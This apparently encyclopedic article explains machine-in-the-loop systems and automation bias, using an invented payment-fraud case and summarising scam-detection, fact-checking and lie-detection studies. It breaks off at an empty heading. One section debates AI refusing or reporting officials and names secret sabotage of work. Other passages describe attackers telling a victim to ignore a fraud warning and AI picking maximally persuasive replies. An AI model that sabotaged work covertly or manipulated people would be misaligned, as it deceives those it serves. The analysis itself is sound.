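# Machine-in-the-loop systems: AI that monitors or advises human decision-makers, and the risk of deferring to it

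## What a machine-in-the-loop system is

In a machine-in-the-loop system, a person makes the decision and a machine advises them, checks their work, or guards them against manipulation (influence by deception, pressure or exploited weakness instead of by relevant reasons). A judge who sees a computed risk score before setting bail works in such a system, as does a writer who uses a spelling checker. Both could do the job without the machine and are free to ignore it.

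A machine-in-the-loop system reverses the roles of the better-known human-in-the-loop system, in which a machine runs the process and a person supervises it, corrects it or supplies the labels it learns from. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two invented cases. In one, a video service chooses what to show its users, and a person corrects it when it picks something inappropriate. In the other, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury, and an AI suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may keep the prescription because the patient is in acute pain, or change it because the patient never mentioned the diabetes. Person and machine exchange information in both cases, but the video service would still choose videos without the person, and the physician would still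 treat patients without the AI.

To classify a real system, one can ask who drives the process and who can be overruled. The answer may differ between parts of the same job, so the label "machine-in-the-loop" fits a particular decision better than a whole product. Natarajan and colleagues point out, for example, that identifying drug interactions is a well-defined task that suits automation, while the diagnosis around it belongs to the physician.

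### A payment example

In this invented example, a finance officer must approve each payment request before her company sends any money. Each request names a payee, a bank account, an amount and a reason. Nearly all are genuine, but occasionally an impostor poses as the chief executive and presses her for an urgent transfer, usually giving a reason not to check with anyone else. The company gives her an AI that reads each request and compares it with past payments. The example suits the subject because the attacker manipulates the officer and does not need to hack the computers.

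The same detection software could serve both the finance officer and a bank's fraud desk. Natarajan and colleagues class fraud detection as automation, because the AI goes through the transactions and flags the suspicious ones for people to confirm. The fraud desk's staff see what the AI has flagged, whereas the finance officer sees every request and would have to decide on each one even if there were no AI.

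### The vocabulary and its critics

Clark, Ross and colleagues, in *Creative Writing with a Machine in the Loop* (2018), proposed the term "machine-in-the-loop" for software that suggests sentences and slogans to writers. The writer supplies some text and the machine returns a suggestion, which the writer is free to discard. This repeats until the writer settles on a version. Participants enjoyed the process, though the suggestions did not necessarily improve the writing.

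*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) introduced the term "algorithm-in-the-loop" for the same arrangement, in a study of the risk scores that American courts use. Green and Chen wanted a new term because developers test the accuracy of the score itself, but a judge makes the decision. In their online experiment, 554 laypeople predicted whether released defendants would reoffend or fail to appear. Participants had a false positive rate of 17.7% without the score and 14.8% with it, while the score alone had a rate of 10.1%. A court that looked only at the score's own rate would expect better decisions than it would get. The experiment also did not show complementarity, in which person and machine together outperform either alone. A later summary, *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020), therefore made the human's decisions the primary outcome to evaluate.

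Natarajan and colleagues prefer "AI-in-the-loop", and *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022) treats "algorithm-in-the-loop" and "decision supporting" as equivalents. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected that "human in the loop" often implies a grudging acceptance of human control. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he proposed the slogan "Humans in the group; computers in the loop" instead. "Human-on-the-loop" usually refers to a person who could intervene in an automated process but does not have to.

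Wilson, Swana and colleagues, in *Humanwashing* (2026), think "human in the loop" and similar phrases, including those that put the computer in the loop, hide who decides what. They trace the metaphor to control engineering. In a 1978 diagram of a remotely operated undersea vehicle, sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back to the actuators, and a human operator can join the circuit. Most decision systems have no such loop, because information arrives from many places and the outcome does not travel back to them. The phrase also has two meanings. Someone whom colleagues keep "in the loop" receives information and normally need not act, whereas a controller in a control loop acts by default. A vendor can truthfully claim the first and let customers assume the second, which the paper calls humanwashing, on the model of greenwashing. The law can reward this, because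 some rights under the EU's data protection regulation apply only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so adding a nominal human may take a system outside them. A law review article, *Humans in the Loop* (2023), had already urged policymakers to regulate the whole human-in-the-loop system instead of carelessly placing a person in it.

The complaint about geometry seems weaker than the practical one. Clark's writers did go round a loop, and Wilson and colleagues themselves accept the metaphor for systems that learn from human feedback. The practical complaint applies to "machine in the loop" as much as to any other phrase. The term doesn't specify whether the finance officer sees the AI's verdict before or after she forms her own, whether a payment goes out if nobody acts, or whether the AI can stop it. A usable description of a system has to state these details explicitly.

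### Four roles for the machine

An adviser gives a recommendation or analysis before the person decides. Pretrial risk assessments, for example, estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested if released, and the judge then rules. Kentucky made them mandatory for pretrial release decisions in 2011. According to an evaluation that Green and Chen describe, the tool recommended immediate release without financial conditions for 90% of defendants. The actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. People can overrule an adviser on a large scale, as these judges did. For the finance officer, an adviser would be a rating displayed beside each request.

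A second reader judges the same case independently, so that the two judgments can be compared. Risk-First's *Human In The Loop*, a page on a risk-management website, mentions NHS Grampian, a Scottish health board, using AI as a "third opinion" in addition to human judgment. This secondhand account shows only that the role exists. In the payment office, the AI and the officer would each reach a verdict before seeing the other's, and the company would review any request on which they differed. If the officer has already seen the AI's verdict, her agreement counts for much less, and the AI has in effect become an adviser.

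A background monitor stays silent unless it detects a likely error, breach or manipulation. Alarm systems in industrial plants work this way. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on automated plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) recommends alarms wherever an operator must quickly notice an improbable event, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". She adds that too many flashing red lights will confuse the operator. The officer's monitor would show a warning only when, say, a message supposedly from the chief executive asks for money to be sent to an unknown account.

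A gate can delay or block a decision. The simplest gates are hardware interlocks, such as the switch that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. Bainbridge advises designers to check an action's effects rather than its steps, unless the order of the steps matters, because a check on effects doesn't depend on how the operator achieved them. A payment gate built on that principle would hold any large transfer to a new account, whatever route the request had taken. Gates fit the definition somewhat loosely, because the officer who starts every payment can no longer complete all of them on her own authority.

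One product can combine several roles, for instance by warning about most suspicious requests and holding a few.

### Names for the errors

Some standard terms describe what the person does with the machine's output, and others describe how well the machine performs before anyone reacts to that output.

| Term | Meaning | In the payment office |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error | The person follows machine advice that is wrong | The AI rates an impostor's request as genuine and the officer pays it |
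| Omission error | The person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out | No warning appears, so the officer does not check an altered account number |
| Over-reliance | The person accepts wrong machine advice | The officer approves whatever the AI rates as genuine, frauds included |
| Under-reliance | The person rejects right machine advice | The AI identifies an impostor, and the officer dismisses the warning and pays |
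| False alarm | The machine reports a problem that does not exist | The AI flags a real request from the real chief executive |
| Miss | The machine fails to report a problem that does exist | The AI raises no flag on an impostor's request |

Commission error and over-reliance overlap, but the first usually refers to a single mistake and the second to a pattern across many cases. Green and Chen define omission errors more broadly than the table does, as failing to recognise that an automated system has erred. The table's narrower wording is useful because it distinguishes harm caused by bad advice from harm caused by the system's silence.

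When the AI makes a mistake, the person can still make the right decision. If the AI misses a fraud and the officer catches it, the company loses nothing. If the AI raises a false alarm and she overrules it, she loses only a few minutes. If she refuses a genuine payment because of the alarm, she has made a commission error. How often people catch the machine's mistakes depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, even correct evidence that contradicts it.

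### Bainbridge's argument about skill

Leaving a person to catch a machine's mistakes is an older worry. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about plants that ran automatically and called on an operator when something went wrong. She argued that a designer who regards operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks the designer could not think how to automate. The operator ends up watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

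Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Researchers now call this loss of unaided ability deskilling. Operators' knowledge of the process also declines, because people recall best what they use often, and they build this kind of understanding only by acting and seeing the result. An operator who has not been running the process lacks a picture of its current state. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to form one. Takeovers tend to happen when something unusual is wrong, so they demand more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants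 of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Monitoring is no easier. She cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic alarms can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates a related point, that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for.

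The most serious difficulty is that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot verify them in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable, using the judgment the company considered inadequate. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Green and Chen find the same problem in decision aids, where institutions adopt algorithms to improve on people's decisions and then rely on those people to oversee the algorithms.

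It is unclear how much of this applies when the person still makes every decision. Bainbridge argued from plant experience and a handful of studies, and did not measure how fast skills fade. The finance officer handles requests all day, so she gets practice, and her work is less monotonous than watching a dial. But Bainbridge also considered computers that only advise, and wrote that people following advice react more slowly and get no practice in being "intelligent". She also reported a study in which performance fell with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

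The officer keeps her skill if she reads each request and forms a view. If she only checks whether the AI has flagged it and then clicks "approve", she is now supervising an automated process, even though the software and her job description haven't changed. Any fraud the AI misses then reaches someone who has stopped reading requests. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

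## Using a machine to protect a decision from human manipulators

The operators Bainbridge described failed because their attention and skill had faded. The finance officer also faces people who want her to fail, such as an impostor who can study how her chief executive writes and pick the hour when she is busiest. An AI that reads the same messages could make checks she has no time for, but it protects her only if she acts on what it finds.

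### The argument that people are unsafe too

A machine could help protect human decisions because human judgment can fail, although plans for safe AI often treat the person as the reliable part of the system who corrects the machine. A machine-learning model can behave well on data like its training data and badly on unusual inputs, and an attacker can search for inputs that make it fail. Human judgment also developed in a limited range of situations, so it probably has similar weaknesses. A person may decide badly after gaining a great deal of power very quickly or hearing a persuasive argument with a hidden flaw.

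People have some protection against manipulation because their intuition and deliberate reasoning check each other. When they hear a clever argument for something cruel, they usually feel that it must be wrong. But cults still recruit people, and intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion and finds reasons for it.

AI may favour the attacker, because he can easily measure success by sending many versions of a message and counting how many victims pay. The defender cannot measure success as easily, because a useful warning and a confidence trick can use much the same words. But the defender's AI can examine a message before anyone reads it. If the attacker's model can predict that the officer will pay after reading it, an equally good model on her side can predict that too and assess whether she would have a good reason to pay. This defence assumes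 that the two sides have comparable models and information, which a small company facing an organised gang may not have.

The comparison between human judgment and machine learning is loose, and explicit reasoning has served people well in many unfamiliar settings. But the case for using a machine in the payment office requires only the weaker claim that people make predictable mistakes under pressure.

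### Guardian angels

The research group Forethought outlines a general-purpose protector of this kind, called a "guardian angel", in *Design Sketches* (2026), a note that its publisher describes as rough. It would run continuously on top of a person's mail, chat, documents and phone, and warn them before they do something they could seriously regret.

The design has three parts. The first collects context, such as recent messages, document changes, recipients, calendar pressure and earlier commitments, and keeps it on the person's own device where possible. The second has detectors for common pitfalls, including legal, financial and security risks, and for signs of a "hot state", in which the person is tired, rushed or upset. The third responds according to how serious the problem looks. It may do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question, or give an explicit warning with its analysis.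 It may also tell a trusted outsider if the person has opted in. Its warnings come with easy alternatives, such as deferring the decision or asking a second person to look.

This is a background monitor that becomes an adviser when it finds something. Forethought designed it mainly to guard against the user's own impulses, but the hot-state detectors are also relevant to manipulation, because scammers try to make their targets feel rushed and alarmed.

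Forethought thinks no part of the design is obviously out of reach, but expects it to be a major software project. The main difficulty is reliability, since people will switch off a guardian that is more annoying than useful. Forethought also concedes that the idea could look paternalistic, and suggests presenting it as a way of "catching silly mistakes". Changing the description would not settle that worry, which depends on what the guardian does. It can ask the officer whether she has checked an account number without interfering with her judgment, but if it decides she is too upset to make payments, it has taken over part of her job.

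How well a machine protects against manipulators also depends on who controls the machine and the information it works from. An outsider controls only his own messages, but a colleague may control the files from which both the officer and her AI learn about a case, and a corrupt decision-maker may control the AI itself.

### An outsider with a forged request

Suppose the finance officer gets a message late on a Friday that seems to come from the chief executive. It asks her to pay a supplier €84,000 by five o'clock and tells her not to discuss it with anyone, because an acquisition depends on it.

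The AI starts by comparing the request with the company's records. The supplier exists, but the bank account is new, the amount is four times the usual invoice, and the sender's address differs from the chief executive's by one letter. The new account and the large amount may be innocent, since suppliers change banks and acquisitions are expensive, but the altered address is harder to explain. The officer can confirm each of these points in a minute, so they are more useful to her than an overall fraud score.

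The AI also points out how the message pressures the recipient. The deadline leaves no time for checks, and the order to keep quiet prevents the one conversation that would expose a fraud. The warning should describe only what the message does, as in "This request asks you not to contact anyone," which is true whether or not the sender is honest.

The officer then checks the sender's identity over a second channel. She rings the chief executive on the number in the company directory, never on one given in the message, because an impostor would supply his own. She shouldn't trust a familiar voice on an incoming call either, since software can clone voices. The AI only finds the right number and reminds her that company rules require the call. Yet this check is probably the most valuable step, because it works even if the message is a perfect imitation.

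If nobody answers, the AI can hold the payment for a while, if the company has authorized it to do so. The delay removes the false deadline that the impostor set and gives a second person time to review the request. That person should see the original message and the list of inconsistencies before hearing the officer's opinion. Otherwise the impostor only has to persuade the officer, who will then persuade her colleague.

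An impostor who knows about the system will prepare for it. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scammer might respond to a "fake prosecutor" warning by producing forged court documents. In the payment office, the impostor's message might add that the new fraud software always flags acquisitions and that the officer should ignore the warning.

### Evidence from simulated scam calls

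*SCRIPTMIND* aims to help people recognise a scam by telling them what the scammer will say next. Kim and colleagues, from two Korean universities and the national police agency, used 571 phone scams in which callers posed as prosecutors to train small language models to detect a scam from part of a conversation, predict the caller's next line and explain its purpose. For contrast, they added an equal number of conversations in which a real police officer issues a summons.

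Training greatly reduced false alarms. The best small trained model judged 98% of the test conversations correctly, while three untrained commercial models, now well out of date, were right on 67% to 90%. Almost all the commercial models' errors were false alarms, which made up 10% to 33% of all test cases. Half the cases were legitimate, so those models flagged between a fifth and two-thirds of the honest callers. The trained model flagged about 2% of them. However, all the honest callers were police officers issuing summonses, so that figure may not hold for ordinary calls.

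Kim and colleagues played a scripted scam call to 98 participants and asked them to rate their suspicion at each of its five stages. One group received no warnings, another received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third saw a prediction of the caller's next words at every stage. The groups did not differ significantly over the first three stages. When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 6.27 with the predictions, 6.00 with the single warning and 5.23 with no warnings. At the last stage, when the caller announced a summons, the averages were 5.73, 5.63 and 4.43, in the same order.

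Kim and colleagues conclude that continuous predictions protect people better than a single warning. In their overall comparison, the single warning did not differ significantly from no warning. But once it had appeared, the group that received it was nearly as suspicious as the group that received predictions. The gap was 0.27 and then 0.10, with standard deviations between 1.5 and 2.1, so it seems too early to say that predicting the scammer's words adds much to one well-timed warning.

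The experiment also measured suspicion, not behaviour. Participants knew in advance that the caller might be a scammer, and they had no money at stake. None of them heard a genuine prosecutor, so the results can't show whether the predictions simply made people suspicious of every official who rang. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) reports that several language models detected phone scams well, but it leaves the effect on users to later research and names the disruption of legitimate calls as an open problem. These studies give good reason to think that software can recognise a familiar scam script, but they do not establish how many victims would hang up when warned.

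### Evidence from fact-checking

Outsiders can also deceive people by making false claims about the world, without impersonating anyone. For such claims, researchers have tested more directly whether a machine's verdict helps people judge what is true.

An early test of AI fact-checks had discouraging results. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Participants saw no fact-checks, fact-checks written by people, or fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, which were compulsory for some and optional for others. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. Compulsory AI fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points,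 a change small enough to be due to chance.

This was largely because of the AI's answers. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones, called 4 of them false and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of these data, puts the model's accuracy at 52% when an unsure answer counts as wrong. The human fact-checks had helped mostly by raising belief in true headlines, which the AI rarely confirmed.

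ChatGPT also misled people. Belief in true headlines that it called false fell by 13 points. Belief in false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, although there were only two such headlines. A similar reaction in the payment office would be dangerous, because the officer might read "unable to verify this account" as mild reassurance. An inconclusive check should therefore come with an instruction, such as to ring the supplier.

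Newer models have had better results. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 with web search and judged between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot version and the type of headline. In the two experiments, a correct verdict raised trust in a true headline by 0.93 and 1.09 points and lowered trust in a false one by 0.78 and 0.85. This largely held even when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), replies tailored to each participant moved beliefs towards the truth by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.10 in the control group.

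People also followed the chatbots in the study by He and colleagues when the chatbots were wrong. Trust in a true headline fell by 0.96 and 1.02 points after a wrong verdict, about as much as it rose after a correct one. Trust in a false headline rose less, by 0.45 and 0.27 points, when a chatbot wrongly endorsed it. Participants seem to have had little ability to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones, so the benefit of such a tool depends mostly on its accuracy. The study design probably makes the chatbots look somewhat better than they were, because no comparison group rated the headlines twice without one.

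That accuracy will be harder to achieve in the payment office. He and colleagues instructed their chatbots to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, so human checkers had already done part of the work. A new payment request has no published fact-check, so the AI needs another way to verify it, such as the company's supplier records or a telephone call.

### A colleague who controls the briefing

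A colleague can steer a decision without saying anything false. Suppose the finance officer must also approve suppliers, and a purchasing manager gives her a summary of three bids. He has left out a fourth, cheaper bid because his friend owns one of the other firms. She has no reason to doubt the summary, and comparing it with past payments would not reveal the omission.

A machine can help if it has its own access to the underlying records. It can compare the summary with the inbox that received the bids, list what the summary leaves out, and note that the manager sent the summary an hour before the deadline. It could also draw up a second briefing from the same files. One of Forethought's other sketches, "deep briefing", describes an AI that sets out who has a stake in a decision, what their incentives are and how the choice looks under different framings. The officer would benefit most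 from seeing where the second briefing differs from the manager's.

If the manager decides which files the AI may read, the AI will miss whatever he withholds, and its agreement with his summary will look like independent confirmation. The company should have someone else choose the files. Honest summaries also leave things out, so the AI should report the missing bid without commenting on the manager's motives. The officer can then ask the manager, who may have a good reason for omitting it.

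Software now exists that tries to detect lies in text, so a machine could be used to judge motives directly. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people get such a tool. They paid people to write true and false statements about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus for a lie that a later reader believed. A language model trained on these statements classified 67% of them correctly. Then 2,040 new participants each judged one statement, knowing that half of all statements were lies.

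Without the tool, participants called only 19% of the statements lies and were right 46% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. When everyone received the model's verdict, accusations rose to 30% and accuracy to 56%, still below the model's own accuracy. When the model reported a lie, these participants accepted its verdict only 40% of the time.

Another group could buy the model's verdict for five pence, and about a third did. When the model predicted a lie, 85% of these buyers made the accusation. They do not appear to have been more inclined to accuse in the first place, because people who asked for a verdict but did not get one did not accuse significantly more often than those who never asked. Von Schenk and colleagues acknowledge that paying for the verdict may have committed the buyers to using it. They also suggest that people can use an algorithm to shift responsibility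 for an accusation away from themselves.

The tool wrongly labelled 47% of the true statements as lies. In an office where most people are honest most of the time, nearly all its accusations would be false. A manager who already suspects someone is also the most likely to ask for a verdict and act on it. Weekend plans are a poor substitute for business documents, and a newer model might do better. But a company can avoid the problem by having the machine compare records instead of judging honesty.

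### A decision-maker who is corrupt

A guardian angel offers little protection against its own user. Forethought's version aims for decisions the user will endorse on reflection, and an officer who is stealing from the company may endorse the theft for the rest of her life. Forethought notes that people can endorse their own decisions even when those decisions are bad for the world. A machine that guards against the officer has to be controlled by someone else, such as the company's auditors, and she must not be able to change its settings or erase its records.

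In the payment office, the machine could detect that she splits large payments to stay under an approval limit, or that a new supplier's address matches her home address. It could decline to write a false justification, keep a record, or send the case to an auditor. Its protection is limited because she knows the controls better than anyone and can do much of her work outside the software.

The same question arises on a far larger scale with public officials. Forethought's 2025 work on AI-enabled coups and the constitution that Anthropic published in 2026 to guide its Claude models both support the view that AI should refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. The argument is that such seizures have required many people to draft orders, move money, watch opponents and carry weapons, and any of them might refuse. If AI systems do this work and obey every instruction, a leader no longer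 needs those people's consent. If the AI systems can also refuse, the leader still faces part of that obstacle.

An AI's refusal is a weaker check in a machine-in-the-loop system than in an automated one. An official whose AI adviser declines to draft an unlawful decree can write it himself or switch to a product that will draft it. The refusal still delays him and may leave a record, but it would matter much more if he had no people who could do the AI's work.

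The main objection is that the AI may obstruct honest people. A minister who restricts travel after a flood, or a government that postpones an election during a war, may be acting lawfully. The AI cannot easily tell from a few documents whether they are, because legitimacy depends on what the law allows, who has consented and whether courts can still intervene. An official's enemies could plant evidence so that the AI stops helping him at a critical moment, and a dishonest official could tell the AI that his plan is a training exercise.

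These objections apply much more strongly to an AI that reports an official than to one that refuses to help. Wrongly refusing to draft a lawful order may delay an honest minister by an afternoon while a civil servant drafts it, but wrongly reporting him to the police or the press may end his career. It seems reasonable to let an AI refuse on fairly strong suspicion, as long as it says that it is refusing and why. A report should require evidence that a person can check, and should go first to a body with the authority to investigate, such as an auditor or a court. Secretly doing the work badly would be worse than refusing or reporting, because an honest official couldn't notice the AI's mistake or contest it.

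### Telling manipulation from persuasion

All these protections depend on the machine recognising manipulation, which it can seldom do from the words alone. "We must sign today" is manipulative if the deadline is invented, but useful information if it is real. Fraudsters usually ask for secrecy, but so do companies negotiating genuine acquisitions.

In the payment office this difficulty is manageable, because the AI can check whether the chief executive sent the message. It does not need a theory of manipulation to do that, which is another reason to favour the telephone call over an analysis of tone.

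Protecting a decision is much harder when the dispute concerns values or strategy and no record can settle it. Suppose someone wants to win the officer over to a political cause through months of friendly conversation. His AI writes ten natural replies to each of her messages, predicts how far each would move her, and sends the most effective one. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of ten will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Each reply is something a sincere friend could have written, and the officer's AI can't see the nine that were discarded.

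Over many messages, the officer's AI might notice that the replies are suspiciously effective and always push the same way. This pattern is evidence of skill and purpose, but it doesn't show whether the reasons are good, because sincere advocates also push in one direction and some are very good at it. An AI that knows the subject could point out a specific error in an argument or a fact it omits, which would help the officer whatever the sender's intentions. If neither she nor her AI can evaluate the argument, the AI can do little more than tell her that the replies are unusually effective.

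Asking whether the officer would endorse the change later, as Forethought proposes for its guardian angels, helps with impulsive mistakes. It works less well against slow persuasion, because a successful manipulator leaves the victim glad to have been persuaded. The defender's tool is also similar to the attacker's. In preliminary research, language models raised belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they lowered it, so the company has to keep its own AI from manipulating the officer too.

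### Good arguments that a filter shuts out

A filter that blocks everyone will stop every manipulator, but the person it protects will lose whatever they might have learned from others. Less drastic filters have the same fault to a lesser degree. One possible design compares each message with what its sender would normally say and treats a large difference as a sign that someone has hijacked the account or manipulated the sender. This would catch the forged request from the chief executive, but it would also flag a colleague who had thought hard about a question and changed his mind. If people learn that unusual opinions trigger the filter, they may stop expressing them, and what the filter treats as normal will start to determine what anyone hears.

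The fact-checking studies showed a small version of this effect when true headlines lost credibility after a wrong verdict. For the finance officer, the worst case is probably a wrongly flagged message from a whistleblower. An employee who discovers that the chief executive is embezzling money might write to her from a private address, asking her to stop a payment at once and begging her not to tell her superiors. A detector trained on scams would very likely flag his message because it is urgent, secretive, critical of someone in authority and from an unknown sender.

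Whether a message comes from an impostor or a whistleblower, the safest response is to deliver it with the AI's observations attached and to check the claim through someone whom neither the sender nor the accused controls. Calling the chief executive was the right way to check the forged request, but she cannot be the one to check the whistleblower's claim. An auditor could examine the payment without revealing who asked. If the software does hold messages back, the officer needs to be able to see which ones and why, and someone other than the chief executive should decide what it holds.

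## Why people defer to machine advice, and how often

When the AI wrongly rates a forged payment request as genuine, the mistake does harm only if the finance officer believes it. In experiments since the 1990s, people have followed wrong machine advice at rates ranging from about one case in ten to every case tested. The rates vary partly because the people and tasks differed, and partly because the researchers counted different things.

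### Reasonable trust and bias

Suppose the AI judges 95% of doubtful payment requests correctly, the officer alone judges 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 doubtful requests, she would misjudge 100 on her own and only 50 if she always followed the AI. She would have judged 45 of those 50 correctly without it, so following the AI causes 45 commission errors. Always following it is still the better policy, unless she can tell which cases the AI got wrong. An experimenter who showed her only those 50 requests would see her accept bad advice every time and might conclude that she was badly biased.

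How much she should trust the AI also depends on evidence about the particular case. She and the AI would disagree on 140 of the 1,000 requests, and the AI would be right on 95 of these, or 68%. Once she has formed a different view, she therefore has less reason to trust the AI than its 95% accuracy suggests. If she has also called the chief executive and learned that the request is a forgery, she should overrule the AI, because a direct denial is far stronger evidence than a general accuracy rate. She shows automation bias if she follows the AI against evidence that strong, or skips an easy check because the AI has already answered.

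To show that people are biased toward machine advice, an experiment must measure how they perform without it as well as how often they follow it when it is wrong, since they would have made some of the same errors anyway. Participants also need some way to notice that the advice is wrong. Several well-known studies did not measure unaided performance.

### Proposed explanations

Accepting an answer takes almost no effort compared with checking it. If people defer to save effort, they should defer more when checking takes more work, and less when they enjoy thinking hard or are paid for being right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias.

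Another explanation is that people with several tasks tend to pay less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. Parasuraman and Manzey took this view in a 2010 review that *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises. They applied it both to automation bias and to complacency, in which people stop monitoring a machine closely because they assume it works. This explanation mainly predicts omission errors, which should be most common when people are busy with something else. Eye trackers should also show people looking less closely at whatever the machine has left unmarked.

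People also learn to trust an aid that is usually right, so deference should grow during a run of correct answers and fall after a visible mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Other early research found that trust drops after an aid's first failure and recovers slowly. Making an AI more accurate can therefore make each remaining error more dangerous, even as the total number of errors falls. If the officer's AI makes one mistake a year, she may have stopped checking its advice by the time the mistake occurs.

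People who share a job with a machine may also feel less responsible for the work, as they do when they share a job with a colleague. If so, they should check more carefully when they must answer for the result, and in one early experiment accountability did reduce automation bias. In a study of pilots, adding a second crew member made no difference. A related motive is the wish to shift blame, which von Schenk and colleagues suspected in users of their lie detector.

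Finally, people may neglect the machine's error rate. The officer treats the AI's verdict of "genuine" as a fact about the payment, although such verdicts are wrong in some known share of cases. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that participants responded to whether researchers described an aid as highly competent or less competent, which contradicts the extreme form of this account, in which information about reliability makes no difference. It seems more plausible that people know roughly how accurate the aid is overall but apply that figure even to a case where they have a specific reason for doubt. For example, an officer might give 95% credence to an AI that is right 95% of the time, even when she disagrees with it.

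These explanations are compatible, and one person may defer for several of them at once. Most experiments cannot separate them.

### Flight simulators and the first reviews

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s and studied it in flight simulators. In one experiment by their group, pilots received a false alert that called for them to shut down an engine. All of them did, a commission error rate of 100%. Yet in interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would respond to such an alert by reducing the engine's power to idle, not by shutting it down. Employees who tell their company that they double-check an AI's advice may also be sincere but wrong.

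Other simulator studies compared people with and without an aid. In a 2001 study, pilots who used an automated alerting system detected fewer engine malfunctions than when they monitored the engines themselves. In 2005, researchers gave experienced air traffic controllers a tool that identified conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the tool failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict it missed than when they had worked by hand. Both results concern omission errors and fit the attention account, though learned trust would also explain them.

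In 2012, Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of automation bias, focused on medical decision support, and found widely varying error rates. Two aviation studies found more commission errors than omission errors, while another found an omission rate of 55% and no commission errors. These rates depend as much on the test as on the people, because a designer will produce omissions by hiding a fault among dozens of instruments, or commissions by issuing a single urgent false alarm.

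The review also identified circumstances that make over-reliance more likely, including inexperience, low confidence in one's own ability, heavy workload and a lack of other information to check the advice against. Inexperienced people usually benefit most from decision support, but they are also among the least able to recognise bad advice.

### Experience with the task

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, examined how experience affects deference. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-ray images used to look for breast cancer) on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists could learn to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

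When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at all three levels of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced group rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced group 25% and the very experienced group 46%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists erred in over half of these cases. No group worked without suggestions, so the study cannot show how many of the errors the wrong suggestions caused.

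A later British study compared the same readers with and without AI. Ten screening readers judged mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. Their median experience was 14 years, according to *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues. The 60 test cases included 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's trade report on the published results, says the median reader missed 29% of those cancers when working alone and 61% when working with the AI.

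The readers also looked at these cancers slightly less. Their eyes settled on a spot 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and stayed there for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. This supports the attention account, but these changes of about 6% and 4% seem too small to explain why the readers missed twice as many cancers. They probably also took the absence of a mark as evidence that the image was normal.

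On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers gave the all-clear more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). So they dismissed its false marks but were reassured when it marked nothing. The exact figures deserve some caution because there were only ten readers and all of them did the unaided round first. The pattern is still worrying for the finance officer's background monitor, because the officer gets no alert when it misses something.

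### Experience with AI

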